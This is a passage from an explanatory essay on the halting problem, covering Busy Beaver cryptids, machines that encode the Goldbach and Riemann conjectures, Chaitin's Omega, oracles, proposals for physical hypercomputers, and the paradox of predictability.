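None of this is a proof, because the rule is not random. Each number determines the next, and nobody knows how to rule out an enormous run of odd ones. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a similar rule in which an even x becomes x/2 and an odd x becomes 3x + 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually leads to 1. As far as anyone knows, solving one problem would not automatically solve the other.

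Researchers call machines like Antihydra "cryptids", after legendary animals such as Bigfoot. Several other six-state cryptids almost certainly do stop, but perhaps only after more steps than any simulation could run. To determine BB(6), mathematicians have to work out whether each six-state cryptid stops. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will, but note that such predictions have often been wrong.

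### Conjectures as halting questions

Antihydra turned up in a search, but people can also build a machine for a specific problem. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check each of these even numbers in order, trying all pairs of smaller primes, and stop if no pair works. It runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. An anonymous contributor wrote this search as a 25-state Turing machine in 2016, and the bbchallenge wiki's *Cryptids* lists a 21-state version that the AI company Google DeepMind produced in October 2026. Anyone who knew BB(21) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the 21-state machine for BB(21) steps, though no physical computer could run it for that long.

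The same method works for any conjecture that a single checkable counterexample would refute. It does not work directly for the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, because no finite search can confirm that a pair is the last.

The Riemann hypothesis can be restated as a search problem. It concerns the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero, and it has consequences for how evenly the primes are spread. Mathematicians have found equivalent statements about whole numbers. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that the divisors of every whole number n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A program can test one n after another and stop if it finds one whose divisors add up to more than the limit.

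In 2016, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Joseph Shunia reduced this to 120 states in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 95 in October, with machines that have the same property.

The answer came a few weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it while working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the theorem matched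 the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

So all three Riemann machines run forever, which no simulation could have established. The proof does not determine BB(95), because that number also depends on every other 95-state machine.

In 1965 James Randels described a machine of fewer than 400 states that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No one knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which showed that it never does. Other halting questions may remain unanswered. Some machines search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, and those axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that the search never ends.

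### Chaitin's Omega

If you know how many programs on a finite list stop, you can work out which ones do, as the example with a million programs showed. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a single number, called Omega, that is enough to do this for every finite list.

The definition uses a programming language whose programs are strings of bits, chosen so that no program is the beginning of another. We toss a fair coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. Omega is the probability that this produces a program that stops. Each k-bit program has probability 1/2^k, so Omega is the sum of 1/2^k over all programs that stop. If the only programs were 0, 10 and 11, and only 10 ran forever, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In a real language the sum has infinitely many terms, and Omega's digits depend on the language.

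Suppose we know the first n binary digits of Omega. They form a number at most 1/2^n below Omega. We run all programs side by side, starting new ones as we go, and add 1/2^k to a running total whenever a program of k bits stops. Eventually the total reaches that number. Any program of at most n bits still running then will never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/2^n and push the total past Omega. So the first n digits are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. There are at most 2^n such programs, because no program is the beginning of another.

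No program can compute the first n digits of Omega for every n, because we could use it to decide whether any given program halts. The digits also can't be compressed much. If a program far shorter than n bits printed the first n digits, we could use it to find an output that no program of up to n bits produces. We could then print that output with a program shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. Using the digits is no easier than finding them, because the running total approaches Omega more slowly than any computable estimate.

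Even so, Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu computed the first 64 binary digits of one Omega in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness* (2002). They chose a particular language for simple register machines, and the Omega for that language is about 0.0079. They had no outside source for the digits, so they determined which short programs stop, partly by running them and partly by proof, and added up the probabilities of those that do. The 64 digits therefore contain no answers that they could not have found directly. A 64-bit program takes up as much space as eight letters of ordinary text.

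### Almost all machines

In their 2006 paper *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, in the model they used, one method correctly decides halting for a share of the n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

The model's tape extends forever to the right but has an edge on the left, where the machine starts. A machine that moves left from the first square falls off, and its run ends. Hamkins and Miasnikov count all n-state tables as equally likely. As long as a random machine keeps entering new states, it reads a new table entry at each step, so its moves left and right are like coin tosses. A state typically first repeats after about √n steps.

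The method is to run the machine until it either falls off the tape or enters some state for the second time. If it falls off first, the method answers the halting question; otherwise it gives no answer. Half of all machines fall off on the first step. A random walk of this kind has about an 8% chance of still being on the tape after 100 steps, and about 2.5% after 1,000. As n grows, the machine takes more steps before it repeats a state, and the chance that it stays on the tape for all of them approaches zero.

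The method decides only those machines that break down before using any state twice. A program that counts, searches or does anything else repeatedly has to return to an earlier state. Even the two-state stroke machine returns to EVEN after two strokes. The vanishing share of machines that the method leaves undecided therefore includes practically every program anyone would want to check, including the machines for Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

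The proof also depends on the tape having an edge. The Busy Beaver machines have a tape that is unlimited in both directions, so they cannot fall off it, and the proof does not apply to them.

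## Oracles, and whether physics could supply one

Every method described so far leaves some halting questions open, because each is an ordinary program. Logicians also ask what programs could do if they had the missing answers. An oracle is a source that a program can consult for correct answers to a decision problem. The definition doesn't specify where the answers come from. A halting oracle gives correct answers about whether ordinary programs halt, meaning programs that consult no oracle.

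A program with a halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture with a single query about the 21-state Goldbach machine. It could also compute BB(n) for any n by querying the oracle about every n-state machine, running the ones that halt, and reporting the length of the longest run.

### Turing's oracle machines

Turing introduced oracles in his 1938 Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which was published the next year. An oracle machine follows a finite table of rules, like any Turing machine, except in one special state. In that state, it reads a marked string on its tape as a yes-or-no question and moves to one of two other states, depending on the true answer. The table does not specify how the answer is obtained. Because the table is still finite, an oracle machine's description also fits on a tape.

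Turing declined to say more about the oracle, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". The remark is probably about Turing machines rather than physics. Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, notes that the thesis describes computable operations simply as those a machine could carry out. If "machine" means Turing machine, the remark follows from Turing's 1936 results.

### The halting proof for programs with an oracle

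A program that can consult the halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program stops. Almost the same proof as before shows that no such program can decide this for all programs that consult the oracle.

Suppose a program H with access to the halting oracle decides halting for all programs with such access. As in the original proof, let q be a program that takes the text of a program p, calls H(p, p), and then loops if H answers "yes" and stops if H answers "no". Because q calls H, which may consult the oracle, q is also a program with access to the oracle, and H has to be right about it. But when q runs on its own text, it stops if H answers that it doesn't and loops if H answers that it stops, so H is wrong about q and cannot exist.

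The halting oracle escapes the contradiction because it only has to answer questions about ordinary programs, and q is not one. Nobody can rewrite q as an ordinary program either, because a halting oracle, unlike Hehner's decider in extended Pascal, has no program text that q could copy and interpret.

A second, stronger oracle would decide halting for all programs that can consult the first. Programs that can consult the second oracle have their own halting problem, which requires a third oracle, and so on without end. In this table, p is always an ordinary program.

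| What programs may consult | A problem they can decide | A problem they cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Is n odd? | Does p stop on x? |
| the halting oracle | Does p stop on x? | Does p print infinitely many digits? |
| the second oracle | Does p print infinitely many digits? | Does p stop on all but finitely many inputs? |

The question about infinitely many digits is Turing's circle-free problem. With a halting oracle, we can ask whether p ever prints a first digit, then a second, and so on. Each is an ordinary halting question about a program that runs p and stops at the n-th digit. If p prints only finitely many digits, the oracle eventually answers "no" and the procedure stops. If p prints infinitely many, the oracle answers "yes" every time and the procedure never stops. The second oracle can decide whether it stops, because the procedure is itself a program with access to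 the halting oracle.

The problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle, as Hamkins and Nenu explain. To see why, take any such program r. An ordinary program can imitate r in rounds, using guesses in place of the oracle's answers. In round s it runs r for up to s steps. Whenever r queries the oracle about a program, the imitator runs that program for s steps and guesses "never stops" if it is still running. It prints a digit after each round, unless the imitation of r halted and went exactly as in the round before.

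If the real run of r stops, it contains only finitely many questions. From some round on, all the guesses at their answers are right, so the printing ends. Conversely, if the printing ends, the imitation stays the same in every later round, so all its guesses were right and it showed the real run of r stopping. So r stops exactly when the imitator prints finitely many digits.

Turing's oracle was of this stronger kind. It answered questions such as whether a given function takes the value 0 for infinitely many numbers. Turing proved that no machine with this oracle can decide whether an arbitrary machine with the same oracle prints infinitely many digits. He remarked that the argument carried over directly from his 1936 paper.

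### What logic leaves to physics

Logic therefore rules out a device that decides halting for every program that can use the device, but it allows a halting oracle for ordinary programs. These programs cannot consult the oracle, so its answers cannot affect what they do, whereas a predictor's answers can affect the world it predicts if the predictor is part of that world. If no such oracle can exist, the reason must be physical.

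Textbooks often blur this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a statement that Turing proved nobody can specify a machine to solve the halting problem, and objects that the proof concerns only Turing machines. It also criticises an argument based on the agreement between the many definitions of computability. Those definitions all try to capture what a person can work out by rule, so their agreement doesn't show what other physical processes can do.

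Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, separate three claims that often go under the name of the physical Church–Turing thesis:

- The modest thesis: a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- The bold thesis: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
- The super-bold thesis: a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of the behaviour of every physical system to any desired accuracy.

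A physical halting oracle would refute all three theses. The super-bold thesis could also fail without one, because it covers questions about a machine's behaviour, including whether it will ever stop. A machine can be easy to simulate step by step even though no program can answer that question.

Quantum physics has a less artificial example. Some materials have a spectral gap, a gap between the lowest energy level and the next. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine from the forces between neighbouring particles whether a material has one. Their proof encodes a program in the forces so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program stops.

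This result does not provide a halting oracle that someone could build and measure, because the proof concerns an infinite lattice of particles and a laboratory sample is finite. A sample may look gapless at one size and have a gap at a larger one, and no program can compute how large it has to be. Enlarging the sample is like running the program for longer. Cubitt also admits that the models in the proof are artificial.

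Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is no evidence against even the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, but that asserting it would be premature. They also consider the modest thesis unsettled. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) reports that nobody knows which version, if any, is correct.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) is more confident. It correctly points out that nobody has shown any proposed device of this kind to be physically realisable, but it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason. If the paper means the physical thesis, this reasoning is circular, because that thesis is the claim in dispute. The original thesis does not support it either, because it is about human calculation.

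### The case for the physical thesis

The most detailed argument comes from Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student. In 1980 he set out four conditions for a mechanical device that works in separate steps without any randomness. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, restate them informally:

- The device passes through a series of states, with a fixed rule leading from each to the next.
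- There is a limit to how complex the structure of a state can be, for example how deeply parts can contain other parts.
- The device has a limited number of types of basic parts.
- The next state of each part depends only on its neighbourhood.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a device computes. The result covers machines that work nothing like a human calculator, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. Any number of cells can change at once, but a Turing machine can still work out the next pattern one cell at a time.

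The fourth condition has a physical basis. If no signal travels faster than light and no part is smaller than a certain size, only a limited number of parts can influence a given part during one step. Gandy pointed out that the conclusion fails in some worlds that obey Newton's mechanics, where rigid rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He also excluded devices that use continuously varying quantities.

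A second argument relies on simulation. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, but did not prove, that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine can calculate what a quantum computer will do, though it may take much longer for some tasks, so a quantum computer cannot decide any problem that a Turing machine cannot. If Deutsch is right, no finite physical system is a halting oracle.

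Physics may also limit how much information a device can hold. According to the Bekenstein bound, a region's size and the energy inside it limit how many distinguishable states it can have. A one-kilogram device 20 centimetres across could store at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

But this bound does not settle whether a physical oracle is possible. A device with finitely many states can answer only finitely many questions, so a lookup table could replace it. The same is true of every real computer, yet we still describe computers as if we could always add more memory. A physical halting oracle would also have to be extendable, so that larger versions could answer questions about longer programs. According to the physical thesis, no law of nature permits such a series of devices.

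### Machines that halve the time of each step

The simplest proposal is a Turing machine that speeds up. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on. After n steps, it has used

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1) = 2 − 1/2^(n−1) seconds.

This total never exceeds two seconds, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in that time.

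To decide whether a program stops, the machine first writes 0 on a square reserved for the answer. It then simulates the program and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square shows the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the claim "no conceivable machine can compute more than a Turing machine" is false.

Known physics offers no way to build one. During the 62nd step, light could travel only about the width of an atom, so no signal could pass between two atoms in time. The 145th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, below which current theories of space and time may no longer apply, and infinitely many steps would still remain. Hodges objects that "accelerated" is a bland word for something that requires a completely different physical world. If such machines existed, any computation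 could finish in as short a time as we liked.

The rules of an ordinary Turing machine also do not fully determine its state after infinitely many steps. The answer square has a final value because it changes at most once, but a square that switched between 0 and 1 forever would have none.

*Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000), by Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis, filled this gap by describing machines that can continue after infinitely many steps. At that point, the machine returns to the start of the tape in a special state, and each square shows 0 if it had settled on 0 and 1 otherwise. These machines can decide the ordinary halting problem, but not which infinite-time machines halt, because the diagonal argument applies to them too.

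### Computers in curved spacetime

Relativity allows clocks to run at different rates, so a computer might have unlimited time while its user waits only an hour. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky described such a scheme in a 1987 lecture. John Earman and John Norton later pointed out a flaw in it. At no moment in their finite life could the user look back on the computer's entire infinite run, so they could learn that a program stops but never that it runs forever.

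A Malament–Hogarth spacetime avoids this flaw. It contains a path along which a computer could run forever, and a single event at which an observer could have received signals sent from any point on that path. Mark Hogarth proposed using such spacetimes for computation. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if and only if the program stops. If no signal has reached the observer by that event, the program never stops.

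Several well-known solutions of Einstein's equations have this property. In 2002, Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a slowly rotating black hole. In the version that Copeland and Shagrir describe, the computer stays on Earth while the observer travels into the hole. As the observer approaches the horizon, the computer's clock speeds up without limit relative to the observer's. A rotating hole does not necessarily crush what falls in, so the observer might survive to read the answer. Németi's group maintains that none of this conflicts with accepted physics and that people might build such a device one day.

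The scheme is also an exception to Gandy's argument, although it uses only two ordinary computers and no signal travels faster than light. Gandy's first condition requires each state to follow from the one before. Copeland and colleagues point out that if the program never stops, the computer on Earth has no last step, so no previous step leads to the observer's final answer, "never stops". The outcome still follows from the starting conditions without randomness.

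The proposal faces serious physical obstacles. A program that never stops may need more and more memory, so the computer would need an unlimited supply of matter and energy and have to keep working forever. If it broke down, the observer would hear nothing and wrongly conclude that the program never stops. Earman and Norton added that signals gain energy on their way to the observer. The later the computer sends a signal, the more energy it has on arrival, without limit. Stray light gains energy in the same way and could destroy the observer. Black holes also lose mass through Hawking radiation and eventually evaporate, unless enough matter keeps falling in. Németi's group has replied to several of these objections, and the dispute continues.

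Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent an infinite speed-up. They begin with flat spacetime, where the user can accelerate away and return while the computer stays put. As in the twin paradox, the user ages less than the computer. But according to quantum field theory, an accelerating user is exposed to heat at a temperature proportional to the acceleration. If the user can survive a temperature T and waits for a time t, the computer's time therefore exceeds the user's by a factor of at most e^(πTt), in units where the constants of nature equal 1.

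At room temperature and with a wait of one second, the limit on the speed-up factor is a number with more than 50 trillion digits. No speed-up of this kind would provide a halting oracle, because the factor is finite and computable, so an ordinary program could do the same work given enough time.

Borsten and Kim derive similar limits for several curved spacetimes, including some of the Malament–Hogarth type. Their work is the strongest evidence so far against relativistic oracles, but it does not prove them impossible in every spacetime. Some of the limits rest on conjectures about quantum gravity, which has no established theory. Borsten and Kim also assume an observer with a body, and set aside one who travels as pure information at the speed of light.

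### Time loops

Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. A computer could use one to send data to its earlier self. This raises the grandfather paradox. If a device sends back the opposite of the bit it receives from the future, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent.

Deutsch suggested a way out that uses probabilities. His rule is that the bit entering the loop always has probabilities that the loop leaves unchanged. For example, if the device receives 0 or 1 with probability one half each and flips it, it sends back 0 or 1 with the same probabilities.

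Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, proved that with loops of unlimited size this rule would make halting decidable. A computer could send a record of the first steps of a program p around the loop and treat it as follows:

- If the record shows p stopping, send it back unchanged.
- Otherwise, toss a coin. On heads, add one more step to the record; on tails, start again with an empty record.

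If p never stops, the only probabilities that the loop leaves unchanged are 1/2 for an empty record, 1/4 for a record of one step, 1/8 for two steps, and so on. These add up to 1, and no record shows p stopping. If p does stop, every record has some chance of growing into a complete one, which then never changes, so the only consistent outcome is that the complete record arrives with certainty. The computer can therefore read the record that arrives and immediately answer correctly whether p stops.

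This would give programs exactly the power of a halting oracle. They still could not decide which programs print infinitely many digits. The result also holds for quantum computers.

Nobody has found a closed timelike curve or shown that one can exist. Even if one exists, the method needs a loop that can carry records of any length. Scott Aaronson and John Watrous had already shown that, with loops of more modest size, a computer can quickly solve only the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps very slowly. Deutsch's rule also breaks down when the loop's size is unlimited. If a loop always adds one step to the record, no set of probabilities stays the same, and the paradox returns. Under a different rule for time travel, which Aaronson and colleagues also studied, programs gain no new power if the loops meet a certain finiteness condition.

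### Uncomputable physical constants

Another proposal is to get the answers by measuring a physical quantity. Suppose all programs without input are listed, and the n-th binary digit of a number is 1 if the n-th program stops and 0 if it does not. If the length of some rod in metres were exactly this number, measuring the rod precisely enough would answer any halting question. Chaitin's Omega would also work. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann has described neural networks that can compute more than Turing machines by using uncomputable numbers as connection strengths.

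Measuring each additional binary digit requires twice the precision. For a rod about a metre long, the 33rd digit corresponds to the width of an atom. The 116th corresponds to less than the Planck length, a scale at which length may lose its meaning. Hodges adds that gravitational waves from a distant galaxy would disturb all but the first few decimal places of any measurement.

Replacing the rod with a biased coin does not help. If the probability of heads were the uncomputable number, we could estimate it by counting heads, but finding n binary digits takes roughly 4^n tosses. For 33 digits, that is nearly 10^20 tosses.

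We also have no reason to expect a physical constant to contain these particular digits. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so some constants of nature may well be. But we can't learn anything about halting from a number with random digits. Hodges contrasts the meaningless output of a random process with Omega, where every digit carries information about programs. No finite measurement could show that a constant is uncomputable, because, however many digits we measure, some fraction matches them all.

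A physical law might also turn computable starting conditions into an uncomputable result. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that this can happen with the wave equation in three dimensions. It is an open question whether the starting conditions they used can occur in nature, and the equation treats space as perfectly continuous.

### How to recognise a halting oracle

Suppose someone claims that a box is a halting oracle. If the box's answer is that a program halts, we can check this by running the program. If the answer is true, the program will eventually stop, but this may take longer than the age of the universe.

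A much faster check is possible in principle. *MIP\* = RE* (Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves that an examiner can check a claim that a program stops by questioning two devices. The devices cannot communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot explain. The examiner sends each device a question and compares their answers. If the program stops, the devices can pass this test every time. If it never stops, no strategy gives them more than a one-half chance of passing, so their chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is below one in a million.

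The examiner's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. A few rounds could therefore confirm that a six-state machine stops, even if no computer could ever simulate its whole run. But the box would have to consist of two suitable devices, and the amount of entanglement they may need has no computable limit.

No such check works for every program that never stops, because halting would then be decidable. The same limit applies to the examiner's test, because an ordinary program can search the two devices' possible strategies and will eventually find a successful one if one exists.

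The box might sometimes supply a proof. For many five-state machines, it could give a set of situations that the machine never leaves and in which it never stops, and a program could check this. But in any formal theory that proves no false statements about halting, some programs run forever without the theory proving it, and for those we would have to trust the box's answer.

Testing the box on known cases could not prove that it is an oracle either. It might correctly classify every machine in the five-state enumeration, but an ordinary program can do that too. Tests could expose a false oracle, since running a program for long enough would reveal a wrong "never stops", but any finite number of correct answers could come from a table. Hodges sees this as a serious problem and asks why anyone should ever believe such a device.

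The best evidence would probably be indirect. If a well-tested physical theory implied that the box worked, and the box gave no wrong answers, we might trust it as we trust general laws that nobody can check in every case. That trust would depend on the theory being exactly right in extreme conditions, where nobody has tested it.

The logician Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, rejects "hypercomputation", the usual term for computing more than a Turing machine can. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), he argued that the supposed extra power in proposals such as Siegelmann's comes entirely from the uncomputable numbers they start with. Hodges reports that Davis also argued that everything we experience is finite, and complained that the word suggests working engineering when many of the proposals are pure mathematics.

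The point about uncomputable numbers is right, and it applies to any proposal that builds the answers into its starting materials, but not to the black hole or the time loop, where both the program and the starting data are ordinary. The argument from finite experience shows that no experiment could force us to accept a halting oracle, but it does not show that no such oracle exists. Hodges similarly replies that experience does not reveal the fundamental physics of space, time and matter.

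### Human minds

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that human minds already exceed the limits of Turing machines. Sieg traces the idea to Gödel, who claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose later based an argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. They argue that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so no such theory captures everything a mathematician can know, and the mind is not a Turing machine. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the theory is consistent. If some theory did capture all human mathematical reasoning, it might be far too complicated for anyone to know that it was consistent. Turing had already given another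 reply in 1947, that mathematicians make mistakes and the theorem does not limit a machine that is allowed to make them too. Penrose also suggests that the brain relies on an undiscovered, uncomputable law of quantum physics, a separate hypothesis that would need physical evidence. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) likewise asserts that non-algorithmic understanding can grasp truths that no program can decide. But nobody has shown that people can answer halting questions in general, and mathematicians still do not know whether Antihydra stops.

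## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

A halting oracle for ordinary programs involves no contradiction, because those programs cannot consult it. When something in the world can react to a device's answers, a simpler argument, which does not involve programs, shows that the device has limits.

Suppose a predictor must show "yes" or "no" on its display at 11:59 to predict whether a lamp will be on at noon. A wire connects the display to the lamp's switch, which turns the lamp on at noon if the display shows "no" and off if it shows "yes", so either answer will be wrong.

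The argument has four premises:

- The predictor covers the lamp, so it always gives a yes-or-no answer about it, and the answer is right.
- The answer comes before noon.
- The answer can reach the lamp.
- Someone can build a lamp that reliably does the opposite of the answer it receives.

These cannot all be true, but any three of them can. A predictor that answers at 12:01 only has to look at the lamp. One that seals its answer in an envelope may be right every time. If the lamp's switch jams, the displayed prediction may be right.

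The hardest claim to deny is that someone can build the lamp. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes green when it receives the prediction "red", and red when it receives "green". Any device with two possible inputs and two possible outputs can work this way. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses a red bulb, a blue bulb and a simple circuit called the "Negator", which reacts to the button the predictor presses.

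A person can also defy a predictor. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a rebellious man called Bob, whose actions a machine predicts with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the predictions. If he sees one, he does the opposite. One possible reply is that the machine would break down whenever anyone tried to show Bob a prediction. The essay finds this reply unsatisfactory because we usually have no independent reason to think that a perfect predictor and a rebel could never meet.

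### A deterministic world

A world is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix everything that happens later. The contrary lamp can exist in such a world. Suppose the predictor shows "no" whenever it fails to reach an answer. The state of the world at dawn may then already determine that the display will show "no" and that the lamp will light. An observer outside this world who knew the laws and that state could calculate both events. The predictor might also calculate that the lamp will light, in a part of its memory not connected to the display. But it cannot display this result, because a "yes" would turn the lamp off.

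More computing power doesn't help either, because the argument assumes nothing about how the predictor reaches its answer. The program q in the halting proof has to call the predictor or copy its text, but the lamp needs only the predictor's answer, which is a single bit. A predictor with a halting oracle inside it therefore fails too, and the argument holds whether or not the physical Church–Turing thesis is true.

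### Why the predictor fails

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could analyse them. A lamp wired to do the opposite of what is predicted is a problem for such an intellect if the intellect is part of the world and has to reveal its predictions. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Most of them reject the premise that the predictor can predict what the lamp will do, but they disagree about why.

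Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor can fully predict itself. As Takács explains, Popper extended this to predicting other systems, because once a system receives information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself as well. This is true of the lamp. Popper also concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic, but that does not follow, because an outside observer could still calculate what the display and the lamp will do. Takács defends a similar conclusion about "scientific determinism", but defines that doctrine as including predictability. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, replies that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something correctly while acting to disprove the prediction, and that it shows nothing about determinism.

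The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choices in the 1960s. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of someone's brain, including the choice that person is about to make. If the person came to believe the description, their brain would change and the description might no longer fit. The scientist could allow for this change, but the revised description would be correct only if the person believed it. MacKay inferred that the person is not unconditionally bound to believe any prediction of the choice. He applied this conclusion only to the person choosing, and accepted that an onlooker who kept quiet could be right.

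In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version without the wire, in which a person has the same data as the predictor, repeats its calculation and then does the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected the next year that this assumes both have enough time. For any given person, some predictor may have time to work through that person's calculation, and for any given predictor, some person may have time to work through the predictor's. But this doesn't mean both can finish when they face each other, because each would need more time than the other. This is a good objection to Scriven, but it doesn't apply to the lamp, which only has to wait for the answer.

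In 2010 the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished an external predictor, outside the world, from an embedded one, which is part of it. They denied only that embedded predictors can predict every event. An external prediction is not an event in the world, so nothing in the world can react to it. An embedded prediction is a physical event, such as a word on a display used to predict whether a lamp will be on. In a deterministic world, the laws and the initial state fix both the display and the lamp, but determinism does not guarantee that the prediction on the display will match what the lamp does.

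Ismael denies coverage for a different reason, which is that an embedded predictor can never have all the data. However many facts it collects, they do not entail that there are no others, and one more force could change the outcome. Relativity also limits how fast signals can reach the predictor. Something that happens at 11:59 up to 18 million kilometres away can still affect the lamp at noon, but at 11:59 no light from it has reached the predictor.

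This explanation misidentifies why the predictor fails. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst points out that a predictor might guess the rest of the data correctly. It would then have the right data without knowing that they were complete, and its prediction about the lamp would still be wrong. Dorst also imagines a small world, similar to the Game of Life but with labelled edges, where a predictor could visit every cell.

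Dorst's own solution is that the predictor cannot know the laws of nature. He defends the view, named after the philosopher David Hume, that laws are summaries of everything that ever happens. The failed prediction is one of the things that happen, so the rules that led to it cannot have been the correct summary. Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future does not exist yet, because otherwise the correct summary would already exist and could be known.

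Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, compare the paradox to a person who correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast, and adds that you will hear the prediction and therefore not have eggs. This description is incoherent, and they think no theory of laws or data is needed to explain why such a thing never happens. They do not reject any single premise of the paradox. Their argument doesn't require determinism, since it also covers a being that receives its information from the future.

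According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's theorem and the impossibility of self-prediction. The comparison with Turing also suggests an answer to Dorst. A predictor with correct data and correct laws has to calculate what its own display will show to calculate the lamp's state. If the display always shows the result of that calculation, the result would have to be the opposite of itself. So the calculation goes wrong or never ends, however good the data are and whatever the laws of nature are.

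### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that every predictor fails on some question, even if nobody builds a contrary lamp. The proof starts from the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow, where a history is everything that happens in the world, past and future. A device has two features in each history:

- Its setup is the way someone has configured it, including the question it has to answer.
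- Its conclusion is the answer it gives, "yes" or "no".

A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer has to be correct in every history with that setup.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. Here it is with the weather at noon as the quantity:

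| History | Setup | Conclusion | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Clear?" | yes | clear |
| b | "Cloudy?" | no | clear |
| c | "Clear?" | no | cloudy |

The setup "Clear?" occurs in histories a and c, and the conclusion is right in both. "Cloudy?" occurs only in b, where "no" is right. The device therefore infers the weather, though the task is easy because nobody ever asks "Cloudy?" on a cloudy day. Under Wolpert's definition, even being right by accident counts as inference. This makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because they rule out accidental success too.

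The first theorem is that no device infers every quantity. For any device, we can choose its own conclusion as the quantity. To infer it, the device would have to correctly answer the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?", but both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

The question can also be about the state of the world at a later time. In a classical, deterministic world, each state at 11:59 leads to one state at noon. The 11:59 states in which the predictor's display shows "yes" therefore lead to a certain set of noon states. The predictor is asked whether the world at noon will be outside this set. If the display shows "yes" at 11:59, the world will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. Two different states never lead to the same one in classical mechanics, so if the display shows "no", the world will be outside the set and the answer is again wrong.

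A predictor of the lamp can succeed by answering late, but that doesn't help here because the question is still about the device's own answer. According to Wolpert, the theorem holds even if someone types the correct answer into the device beforehand. But the theorem doesn't make any particular quantity unpredictable, since for each quantity some possible device infers it. A question about a vast set of states at noon may also interest no one.

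Another theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if they are "distinguishable", meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. A simplified version of Wolpert's example has four histories. Each row is a setup of device A, and each column is a setup of device B.
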